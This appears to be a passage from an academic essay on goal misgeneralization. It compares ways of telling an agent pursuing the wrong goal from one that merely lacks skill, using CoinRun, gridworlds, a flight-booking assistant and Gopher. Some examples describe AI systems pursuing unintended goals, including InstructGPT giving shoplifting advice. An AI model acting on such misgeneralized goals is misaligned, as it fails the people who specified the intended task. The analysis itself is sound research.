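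Marton's choice has some merit, because the evidence came from the tree and not from how well the agent performed. An observer who can read the policy does not have to guess a goal from its successes. But Marton found a rule about neighbouring squares that specifies no destination, much like the right-mover's habit in the corridor. The thesis shows convincingly that the agent had learned the wrong rule, and calling that rule a goal adds little.

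### Pictures of keys, and shields without monsters

In Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". The second half makes this description very hard to contradict, because it does not say when or how often the agent should visit a chest.

The agent's attempts to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory are a better test of charity. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent "gets distracted" by them, which implies a lapse. An observer who allows no lapses has to attribute a different goal to the agent. "Touch anything that looks like a key" covers the pictures, but the agent does not seem to succeed in touching them, so it would be bad at that goal. "Be as close as possible to pictures of keys" would make it competent again. Each change is meant to preserve the agent's competence, but it makes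 the goal a worse explanation of the rest of the agent's behaviour.

A simpler explanation is that the agent wants keys and mistakes the pictures for keys. Keys were scarce in training, so the agent probably rarely held one for long and had little chance to learn the difference. This explanation combines a goal with a mistake, and we can't attribute the mistake to the agent if we strictly assume that it is good at what it is trying to do.

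Monster Gridworld has a different problem, because the attributed goal contains an adjustable number. Shah and colleagues built a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for each collision with a monster. If it had a shield, it lost no points and the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. Collecting a shield earned no points. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

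Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, but they did not ignore apples. Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum between preferring shields only when monsters are present, as intended, and always preferring them.

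Suppose a shield is worth w apples to the agent after the last monster is gone. The intended value of w is 0, and a very large w is the fully wrong goal. An observer who can choose any w in between can make many mixtures of apples and shields look near-optimal. An agent that wasted its steps would still look suboptimal, because another agent could collect more of both and so do better for any positive w.

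The agents trained on short episodes pass this test because they collected more shields than those trained on long ones. But an agent that meant to switch to apples but was slow to do so would also collect a mixture, as would a group in which only some agents switched. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length and reported averages that left out the best and worst, so an average in the middle does not show that any one agent had an in-between goal. Training on 100-step episodes removed the problem, but we would expect that both if the agents had valued shields too highly and if they had never learned when to stop.

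### Classifiers that "detect rulers"

Shah and colleagues also apply the idea to image classifiers from earlier studies. One is Hadshar's example of the tumour classifier, which was more likely to classify a tumour as malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Another was meant to detect pneumonia, and predicted it more often for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. Shah and colleagues suggest that the first can be interpreted as having the goal of detecting rulers, and the second the goal of detecting the hospital.

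A classifier can be more likely to say "malignant" when a picture contains a ruler without being near-optimal at detecting rulers. Suppose half of the pictures contain a ruler, and the classifier says "malignant" for 60% of those and 40% of the others. As a ruler detector, it is right 60% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. The presence of a ruler biases its answers, and the observer has mistaken that influence for a goal.

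A third classifier fits the description much better. Researchers deliberately trained it to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf appeared with snow. It answered "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" if there was none, whatever else the picture showed. It was apparently very good at detecting snow, so it meets the near-optimal requirement.

Shah and colleagues' table lists the same retained capability, "image feature detection", for every classifier. This is too broad to be useful. A retained capability should be one that the system could have lost, but any classifier whose answers depend on the image at all is detecting some feature of it.

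### When charity can be tested

The best defence of charity is that an attributed goal can predict behaviour the observer has not yet seen. If the prediction could have failed and did not, the goal is more than a description chosen to make the agent look competent. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent's goal was to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. An agent with the goal of being at the wall should have stopped or come back.

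The test also counts against the more familiar description, that the agent wanted to reach the right-hand end of the level. Such an agent had no more reason to walk through the wall than one that wanted the wall itself. The description "move right" survived the test, and it is the one closest to a mere habit. Charity was useful here because it produced competing descriptions that the experimenters could test against each other, and because they were willing to give one up.

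However, a goal can predict behaviour without predicting success. *Focus*, a forum post about goal-directedness, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a strictly better program. It still makes sense to say that AlphaGo is trying to win, because this helps an observer predict its moves, such as defending stones under attack. An observer who assumed that AlphaGo was good at what it was trying to do would have to conclude that it had a different goal, such as losing slowly, when it played AlphaZero.

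This suggests that a better rule than charity is to prefer the goal that best predicts the agent's behavior, even if the agent is bad at achieving it. In Keys and Chests, an experimenter could compare two possible goals, without assuming that the agent succeeds at either, by moving the inventory display to another corner. An agent that wants keys and mistakes the pictures in the display for keys should follow the display, while an agent that wants to be in the top right corner should stay there.

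Sometimes the evidence of skill is already in the data. Shah and colleagues trained another agent to chop trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing, so the agent did best by sparing them when they were scarce. They measured its eagerness to chop with

affinity = (agent's score − random policy's score) / (greedy policy's score − random policy's score),

where the greedy policy chops as fast as it can. The fully trained agent had an affinity near 0 with one to six trees left. An untrained agent acts at random and so has an affinity of about 0 too, because it cannot chop well. But the trained agent's affinity rose sharply with seven or more trees, so it could chop and was leaving the last few alone. Here an observer can tell restraint from clumsiness without assuming that the agent is competent.

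Without such evidence, an observer who assumes that the agent is good at what it is trying to do mistakes clumsiness and bias for preferences. The observer concludes that the agent that switches too late values shields, and that the classifier misled by rulers is looking for rulers. This mistake also distorts any count of failures, because the observer counts these capability failures as examples of goal misgeneralization.

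### Whether consistency can replace competence

An observer might avoid attributing competence altogether by asking only whether the agent fails in the same way each time. A pursuer of a wrong goal should fail consistently, and an incompetent agent should fail in all sorts of ways. Hägele and colleagues divided language models' errors on this basis:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average outcome and the target, and variance is how much outcomes differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. The target is the intended answer, so measuring error-incoherence doesn't require attributing a goal to the agent, which avoids the circularity.

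But it sorts agents badly in the corridor. Suppose the coin is in cell 2 and error is the agent's squared distance from the coin at the end of the walk.

| Agent starting in cell 4 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always walks to cell 7 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Always freezes in cell 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Goes to cell 1 or cell 7, equally often | 13 | 4 | 9 | 69% |

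The frozen agent is as consistent as the cell-7 seeker. The third agent seems inconsistent, but its goal might be to reach either end of the corridor, in which case it takes the shortest route every time.

The frozen agent has a counterpart in one of Hägele and colleagues' own experiments. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. At some point the smaller networks could no longer follow the correct path and got stuck, which reduced their variance and so made them more consistent.

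*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post about the study, objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity, or inclination to do the right thing. The post adds that a broken model which always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent. One of the study's authors replied that this was correct, but did not see what the contrast between ability and propensity was meant to be. It is the contrast between capability and goal misgeneralization, which the measure was not built to draw. In another reply, an author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and this name fits what the study measured.

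High variance is still useful evidence that an agent isn't steadily pursuing a single outcome, but low variance on one task is only weak evidence that it is, because an agent that is stuck also has low variance. Consistency across different tasks would support a goal, as when the key collector takes a new route through every maze and ends up at the keys each time. But an observer can see what those routes have in common only by describing them in terms of the keys, so measuring this kind of consistency requires some candidate goals to compare.

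## Scoring every candidate goal at once

An observer can judge whether an agent is goal-directed without first choosing among several candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, Definition 2.1, on this idea. The observer compares how well all the candidate goals together predict the agent's behaviour with how well a collection of goalless rules predicts it. If the goals predict it better, the agent counts as goal-directed, and the observer then asks which goal it probably has.

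### Agents and devices

The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), a paper on when a system is worth calling an agent. The paper describes every system both as an agent, which pursues a goal, and as a device, which follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path curves. AlphaGo's move-choosing network is easier to describe as an agent, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

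Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a policy did on one occasion. Langosco and colleagues define two probabilities for it:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over candidate reward functions R and the second over devices d. Each η is a prior, the weight the observer gives a candidate before seeing the behaviour. In Langosco and colleagues' slides, the first quantity is the probability of the behaviour if the policy is goal-directed, and the second is its probability if the policy is not.

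Under Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward after the shift and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. An observer who starts with even odds between the two descriptions can turn them into a probability:

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

The observer can then rank the goals, because the probability of R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

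Competence comes in through an error rate, e. In the version that Langosco and colleagues computed, a goal-seeker takes a step on a shortest route to its goal with probability 1 − e and otherwise moves at random. The observer averages over every possible error rate:

p_agt(τ | R) = ∫₀¹ p_e(τ | R) de.

An agent with e = 0 never slips, and one with e = 1 moves entirely at random. The observer doesn't have to decide how competent the agent is before considering its goal. With a high error rate, almost any walk is compatible with almost any goal, but each particular walk is also improbable. A goal that fits the behaviour only if the agent made many errors therefore gets a low score.

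### Two walks in the corridor

Suppose the agent in the seven-cell corridor can only step left or right. A random step matches its preferred step half the time, so it takes the preferred step with probability 1 − e/2 and the other with probability e/2. It starts in cell 4 and steps right three times. The observer considers two goals, cell 1 and cell 7, and two devices, "always left" and "always right". The observer applies the same error rule to all four and gives equal priors to the two options within each pair.

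| Description | Probability of three steps right |
|---|---|
| Seeks cell 7 | ∫(1 − e/2)³ de = 15/32 ≈ 0.469 |
| Seeks cell 1 | ∫(e/2)³ de = 1/32 ≈ 0.031 |
| Always right | 15/32 ≈ 0.469 |
| Always left | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 |

Both pairs average 0.25, so the probability of "agent" is exactly one half. A single walk to the right is no evidence for a goal over a habit. Definition 2.1 requires p_agt to be greater than p_dev, so it would not count this walk as goal misgeneralization.

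Now suppose the observer sees two walks, one from cell 2 and one from cell 6, and both end in cell 4. The possible goals are cells 1, 4 and 7, and the devices are the same as before. All four steps lead towards cell 4, so the probability given that goal is ∫(1 − e/2)⁴ de = 31/80 ≈ 0.388. For either end of the corridor, two steps are right and two are wrong, which gives ∫(1 − e/2)²(e/2)² de = 1/30 ≈ 0.033. Each device also gets two steps right and two wrong. The results are

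p_agt = (0.3875 + 0.0333 + 0.0333) / 3 ≈ 0.151 and p_dev ≈ 0.033,

so the probability of "agent" is about 82%. Given that it is an agent, the probability that it seeks cell 4 is about 85%. An agent that wanted to be at one end would be most likely to produce these walks if e were 1, in other words if it were not steering at all.

Starting the agent in different places helped distinguish a goal from a habit here. A habit of moving right and a goal of being in cell 7 produce the same steps from any cell to its left, but an agent that always steps in the same direction can't reach a middle cell from both sides.

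### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tested Definition 2.1 in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible goals were all the accessible squares plus the intended goal, with equal priors. They constructed four types of trajectory:

| Constructed behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a shortest path to a fixed goal, as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
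| Takes a shortest path to the old goal after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Starts somewhere new and mostly moves at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Takes a shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers mean better predictions, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the second row, which represents goal misgeneralization, the goals score better than the devices by 15.9, which gives odds of about eight million to one. In the third row, which represents capability failure, the devices score better by about 3. The fourth row also scores as an agent, and it would count as goal misgeneralization if its reward were not high.

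These results show that the calculation works on behaviour that matches its assumptions. None of the trajectories came from a trained policy. The researchers drew shortest paths to a square and then scored them with a model of agents that take such paths. For the capability failure, they moved the agent in a random direction at each of 50 steps, unless it crossed the one path it had memorised, which it then followed to the goal.

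The margin for the capability failure is also less informative than it looks. A walk of 50 random steps in four directions has probability (1/4)⁵⁰, and its negative log is 69.3. The devices therefore predicted this behaviour about as well as guessing would, and they scored better than the goals only because the goals did slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues had found the same with a random walk of 100 steps, which scored 141.64 as a device and 144.11 as an agent, for a 92% probability of "device". Guessing would have scored 138.6, which is better than both. In these cases "device" means that no goal on the list helped predict the behaviour, which is a weaker finding than that the system follows a rule.

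The test left out the hard cases, such as an agent that gets stuck in one place or one that has only a habit of going right. Either would have been more informative than an agent that wanders.

### Changing one assumption at a time

To make these calculations, the observer must supply a list of goals, a prior over them, a class of devices and a model of how agents choose their steps. The next table shows the results for the two corridor cases when these are changed one at a time.

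| Case and change | p_agt | p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps right, as above | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| Devices are all 128 rules from cell to direction | 0.250 | 0.125 | 67% |
| Two walks to cell 4, as above | 0.151 | 0.033 | 82% |
| Cell 4 is not on the list of goals | 0.033 | 0.033 | 50% |
| Cell 4 has a prior of 1/10, the ends 9/20 each | 0.069 | 0.033 | 67% |
| A third device steps right in cells 1–3 and left in cells 5–7 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 50% |
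| Devices are all 128 rules from cell to direction | 0.151 | 0.063 | 71% |
| The error rate is fixed at 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.008 | 97% |

The second row is the strangest, because the agent now looks goal-directed as a result of the observer considering more devices, most of which fit the walk badly. "Always right" is still one of the 128 devices and fits as well as before, but its prior has fallen from 1/2 to 1/128. Averaged over all the devices, each step in a new cell has a probability of 1/2, so three steps have a probability of 1/8.

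The row with the third device comes closest to the original problem. In every cell except cell 4, that device does what a seeker of cell 4 does, so the observer can describe the same behaviour as a device's or a goal-seeker's. To distinguish the two, the observer has to say which description is simpler or deserves more weight for some other reason. The reward R_π, which rewards a policy for doing whatever it does, is a device in this sense. Definition 2.1 gives useful results only if the observer excludes such rewards from the list of goals or gives them very little weight. Charitable observers need similar limits on which goals they permit.

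Orseau and colleagues considered basing all the priors on simplicity. Each device would get a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. But one possible program is an interpreter that takes a goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. If the interpreter is c bits long, any agent can be redescribed as a device using at most c extra bits, so the odds in favour of "agent" can never rise above about 2^c, however long the observer watches. Counting a program's running time as well as its length weakens this effect, because planning takes time. But agents are not penalized for the time they spend planning, so everything may then look like an agent. They suggested compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. That may be reasonable, but it is a choice, and they describe the resulting probability as subjective.

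In grid experiments by Orseau and colleagues, changing one assumption reversed a result. A triangle moved as if towards one balloon, then turned and went to another. When they assumed that agents keep one goal throughout, the agent description scored 92.1 and the device description 64.5. Lower scores are better, so the triangle counted as a device. When they allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the same path became strong evidence of an agent.

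The scores also depend on how errors are defined. Orseau and colleagues define e as the probability of a step that is not among the best ones, so at e = 1 the agent always takes a wrong step. With only two possible steps, an agent that wants cell 1 and always errs explains three steps to the right exactly as well as one that wants cell 7 and never errs, because both goals average 1/4. Having four directions largely removes this tie, since an agent that errs spreads its probability over three wrong steps.

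### Agents that know the maze

The goal-seekers in these calculations know where their goal is and take the shortest routes to it on the true map, so p_agt(τ | R) again includes the true-belief assumption.

Suppose the coin is in cell 2 and the agent walks from cell 4 to cell 7. If the only candidate goals are the coin and cell 7, the odds are 15 to 1 for cell 7, or about 94%. Now suppose we add a third candidate with the same prior, an agent that wants the coin but thinks it is in cell 7. This candidate fits the walk perfectly, and the probability that the agent wants cell 7 falls to 48%. Yet p_agt rises from 0.25 to 0.32, so the agent looks more goal-directed. Its behavior is therefore more likely to count as goal misgeneralization under Definition 2.1, although the agent may well have the intended goal.

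An agent given a complete map may still represent it inaccurately. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a complete text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square. They trained a probe to recover the model's representation of each square from its internal activity. The recovered maps usually put the agent and the goal within about two squares of the right place but often missed walls. When they compared the model's moves with the best moves on each map, they found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the recovered one.

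An observer who assumed that the model knew the maze would count all those moves as slips and raise the estimate of e, or look for a stranger goal. The evidence that the moves came from false beliefs is suggestive at best. The probe may have introduced some of the errors in the recovered maps. Arghal and colleagues also found that the model's moves did not change when they altered the activity in single layers at the positions their probe had read, so the model may not have been using that information in the form the probe found.

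False beliefs also limit what an observer can predict. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a model of the world guides the agent, and derives bounds on how far its past behaviour determines what it will do in a new environment.

### Goal-directed but clumsy

Definition 2.1 has another problem that better priors would not fix. It replaces "continues to act capably" with "acts in a goal-directed manner", but a system can pursue a goal without doing so capably. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. It still scored as an agent, by 72.0 to 83.5, because reaching a distant balloon at all is hard to explain as a reaction to the nearest square.

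A coin-seeker that wandered like this after a shift might run out of time and earn nothing. Its reward would be low and its behaviour goal-directed, so Definition 2.1, read literally, would count it as having misgeneralized its goal even though it was heading for the coin. An observer could catch this mistake by checking whether the intended goal is the most probable one. The informal definition requires the agent to appear to optimize a different reward, but the formal one omits this condition. The formal definition also makes no comparison with training, so it omits "retained" as well as "capable".

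Shah and colleagues note that their own account also differs in requiring the model to be able to achieve the intended goal after the shift. If it can't, they call the failure a capability failure. Suppose the agent in the corridor lost the ability to step left when the coin moved to cell 2. If it then walked to cell 7 in a way that scored as goal-directed, Definition 2.1 would count this as goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would not.

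Langosco and colleagues call their definition "practically limited" because useful priors over objectives are hard to define and the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They add that dividing everything into agents and devices is restrictive, and that systems of several agents do not fit this division naturally. They did not compute the two probabilities for the trained CoinRun agent, and the result might have depended heavily on which devices they allowed, since "move right" can be either a goal or a habit. Later experimenters have also avoided the full calculation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, for instance, justifies the label "goal misgeneralization" by the agents' scores on one proxy goal.

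### Comparing an agent with chance

Some later measures keep the comparison of probabilities but drop the devices. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, the measure that Rajcic and Søgaard criticised. Entropy measures how random a policy is. For a given goal U, and for each level of success that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves that level. These policies represent everything from a hopeless pursuer of U to a perfect one. The score is how much better the best-fitting of them predicts the agent's decisions than guessing does:

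MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[Σ_D (log π*(D) − log(1/N_D))],

where D is a decision and N_D is the number of options.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, with an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. As with e in Definition 2.1, nobody has to specify in advance how competent the mouse is.

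MEG also accounts for how hard a goal is to achieve, which the usual tests for a "non-trivial" goal leave out. MacDermott and colleagues trained policies to reach a goal region at the edge of a small grid while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the region, the optimal policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies could do well and success was weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for the region. The score stayed high when the program could search for the goal that best fitted the policy, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal fitted it better.

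Comparing an agent only with chance loses information needed to sort failures. Take the agent that steps right three times with the coin in cell 2, and measure utility by how far right it gets. It scores 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08, the maximum, whether it wants cell 7 or merely has a habit of moving right. If utility is closeness to the coin, it scores 2.08 again, because MEG gives as much credit for reliably getting the worst outcome as for reliably getting the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative when the agent does worse than chance. It would still depend on which variables the observer measures. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for directedness towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving the actions out.

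"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also notes that MEG depends on the situations in which the observer measures it. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first steps differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. The paper suggests that we might distinguish true goals from spurious ones by whether they keep predicting behaviour across distribution shifts, but leaves this to future work.

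Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming a goal altogether. They compare how likely a policy is to arise in two ways:

G(π) = P(π | optimal for a randomly drawn reward) / P(π | drawn at random from all policies).

A policy scores highly if it is optimal for many rewards. Computing this score directly is intractable, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell goal-directed policies from others in small random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how often a policy chose an action that left it in the same state, since goal-directed policies tended to avoid such actions. This clue should help the classifier recognize that an agent that freezes wherever it is put is not goal-directed. But the classifier doesn't identify which goal a policy has, so it cannot distinguish an agent that misgeneralized its goal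 from one that works perfectly.

### Allowing for what the agent can do

A low score on any of these measures can mean that an agent was not trying or that it was not able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures on this ground and divide by an estimate of ability:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of its capabilities − random return).

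Everitt and colleagues gave language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic wooden-block puzzles simulated in text. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could first measure the blocks any number of times with a noisy ruler. To estimate capability, they separately asked each model to find the height of a single block, then simulated the tower that a model with that accuracy would build.

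Most models performed below their estimated ability. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. The ranking of models was roughly the same across four kinds of task, which suggests that the measure captures a stable property of the models.

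Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in theory separate pursuing a goal from being able to reach it, because it states the goal in the prompt and measures ability on a smaller task. But the estimate of ability also comes from behaviour, so it assumes that the model tried its best on the smaller task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, a model builds towers of 16.5 cm, and its true ability would give 18 cm. Its score should be 0.5. If the model was also careless when measuring single blocks, the simulation might predict only 17 cm, and the model's score would rise to 0.75. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and defend it by arguing that short tasks need less persistence.

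The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Goal misgeneralization concerns goals a model acquires in training, and Everitt and colleagues did not measure directedness towards those. For example, a model may give up some accuracy because it acquired a goal of finishing quickly.

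## Testing capability separately, by quick tuning

Everitt and colleagues could measure how fully a model used its abilities because they had chosen its goal. Nobody can do this for the CoinRun agent, but its designers can still test it on the goal they intended. Shah and colleagues built their definition of goal misgeneralization around such a test. An experimenter first checks whether the agent could quickly learn to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, and only then asks what else it might be pursuing.

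### Capability first, goals second

A model is capable of a task X in a setting Y, on this definition, if someone can quickly tune it to do X well in Y, compared with learning X from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the model on a small amount of data. The model's behaviour in Y is consistent with the goal of doing X if it does X well there without any tuning. A failure in a test setting is goal misgeneralization if

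1. the model is capable of what the intended goal requires,
2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Let K(Y) be the set of tasks the model is capable of in Y, and G(Y) the set of tasks it does well there without tuning. A task the model does well without tuning is one it is capable of, so G(Y) is a subset of K(Y), and a model's goals are the capabilities it exhibits without tuning. If s is the intended task, the definition requires that s be in K(Y) but not in G(Y), and that G(Y) contain some other task.

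Quick tuning removes the circularity by making the dependence between capability and goal run only one way. An experimenter can find out whether a task belongs to K(Y) by naming the task and tuning the model on it, without first deciding what goal the model is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues' informal definition required an observer to decide on the apparent goal R′ first, whereas Shah and colleagues ask about competence at the intended goal, which the designers can state.

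The requirement that some other goal fits rules out much less, because some goal, such as R_π, always fits unless the observer also requires the goal to be non-trivial. The sphere-visiting agent that got stuck when its view was upside down would probably relearn to navigate faster than an untrained network. If so, it was capable of the intended task, and the goal "stay near the top of the map" fits what it did. Shah and colleagues class this failure as capability misgeneralization, but it would meet all three conditions if the goal did not have to be non-trivial.

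The designers' intention also has to be clear. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization, because the people who rated the model's answers in training were told to put helpfulness first. If the raters would have preferred the harmful answer, the model did what its training rewarded.

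### Booking a flight

Shah and colleagues work through the definition with an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by

score = w₁ × cost + w₂ × stops + w₃ × night,

where "night" is 1 if any part of the trip is at night and 0 otherwise, and it books the flight with the highest score. It learns the weights by searching for values that reproduce Alice's past choices. Alice's own weights are [−1, −5, −3], so she dislikes cost, stops and night flights. The assistant happens to learn [1, −5, 2]. The table shows the two choices it learned from, followed by a new choice between two non-stop flights.

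| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score by intended weights | Score by learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, Alice's pick | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| First choice, rejected | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| First choice, rejected | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| Second choice, Alice's pick | 8 | 0 | 1 | −11 | 10 |
| Second choice, rejected | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| Second choice, rejected | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |
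| New choice, cheap day flight | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| New choice, expensive night flight | 9 | 0 | 1 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights reproduce Alice's training choices, because each time she took the only non-stop flight. When every flight is non-stop, the assistant books the expensive night flight that Alice would like least.

To decide what the assistant is capable of, Shah and colleagues must define quick tuning for it. They call this "a thorny question" and assume that an engineer can change the weights directly, since there are only three and each has a clear meaning. The assistant is therefore capable of picking the most expensive flight, with weights [1, 0, 0]. It isn't capable of picking the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them. Setting the weights to [−1, −5, −3] makes it book as Alice would, so it is capable of the intended task,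 and its failure is goal misgeneralization.

Many other weights also fit the training choices, which require only that w₂ be no greater than any of 3w₁, w₃ − w₁ and w₃ + w₁. The weights [0, −5, 2] meet this condition, and an assistant with them would also pick the expensive night flight, even though cost has zero weight. An observer can therefore establish that the assistant misgeneralized without knowing whether it favours high prices or only night flights. Shah and colleagues accept that their definition does not give a unique goal.

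The example is simple because an engineer can see which part of the assistant searches and which part holds the weights. Treating the search as capability and the weights as the goal separates the planner from the reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved cannot be done from behaviour alone. Under this split, the assistant cannot have a capability failure if Alice's preferences depend only on a weighted sum of cost, stops and night flights, but it could if she also cared about legroom.

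### Applying the definition to "What's 6?"

The definition is harder to apply to Gopher, the language model that output "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, preceded by instructions describing a computer that gives the answer once it has the values of all variables. Shah and colleagues generated 100 random prompts for each number of unknowns from zero to three, and measured how likely the model was to continue with a question or an answer. It produced the right number of questions with one or three unknowns, so it failed only when there were none.

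Here the intended task is to evaluate expressions without unknowns, asking as few questions as possible. Without tuning, Gopher fails at this and reliably asks at least one question before answering. It is less certain whether Gopher is capable of the task. Shah and colleagues list arithmetic and querying the user as its capabilities, apparently based on its behavior, since it answered 8 once the user had told it that 6 was 6. Adding one or two worked examples without unknowns would probably stop the redundant questions. Training a new network to hold such a dialogue would take far more data, so by that comparison Gopher is capable and its failure is goal misgeneralization.

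However, Gopher learned this task from ten examples in a prompt. If "from scratch" means starting from Gopher without those examples, then the ten examples are all of its training, and tuning it with two more is not obviously quick.

Several goals fit the behaviour, including "ask before answering" and "make the dialogue look like the examples". Gopher might also have mistaken 6 for the name of an unknown, which would make its question reasonable. But it then added 2 without asking what 2 was, which counts against this explanation.

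### How quick is quick?

Shah and colleagues adapted their account of capability from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, a language model that writes programs. Chen and colleagues allowed prompting, fine-tuning on much less data than the original training, and even surgery on the network, provided that the method "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". An experimenter who could already tell latent capabilities from new ones would hardly need the test, so in practice experimenters have to treat fast learning during tuning as the sign that the model already had the skill.

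In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) provide data on how well quick tuning indicates a retained capability. They trained small language models to write simple stories with features such as a plot twist, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The researchers then trained these models to write twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen a story with a twist. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist for two of the suppression methods and the control.

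| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed by filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Twists suppressed by filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control, never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Before retraining, the control wrote as many twists as the model trained with both filtering and randomisation. After 30 steps of retraining, the control was clearly behind. By 3,000 steps it had caught up, so an experimenter who allowed that much tuning would mistake a skill the control had just learned for one it already had.

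Comparing the tuning time with the time needed to learn from scratch helps, but somebody still has to choose a threshold for "quick". In another experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a network to count one letter, fine-tuned it to count a different one, and then trained it to count the original letter again. Recovery took between 100 and 1,000 steps in favourable cases and about 3,000 in a harder one. A comparison network that had first learned only the other letter needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The harder case therefore took about a third fewer steps than the comparison, which might or might not count as quick.

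The number of steps may also be the wrong thing to count. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information a model absorbs in training:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on example i just before it trains on that example, in bits, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. Suppose two models start with an error of 4 bits and finish at 0.5 bits after 100 examples. If the first reaches 0.5 bits after a single example, it absorbs 3.5 bits. If the second improves steadily over all 100, it absorbs about 175. The first model looks more like one that already had the skill and only had to learn when to use it. But the measure depends on the training method and doesn't provide a threshold for separating existing skills from newly learned ones. Donoway and colleagues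 also show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule, so a small dataset does not guarantee that tuning taught the model little.

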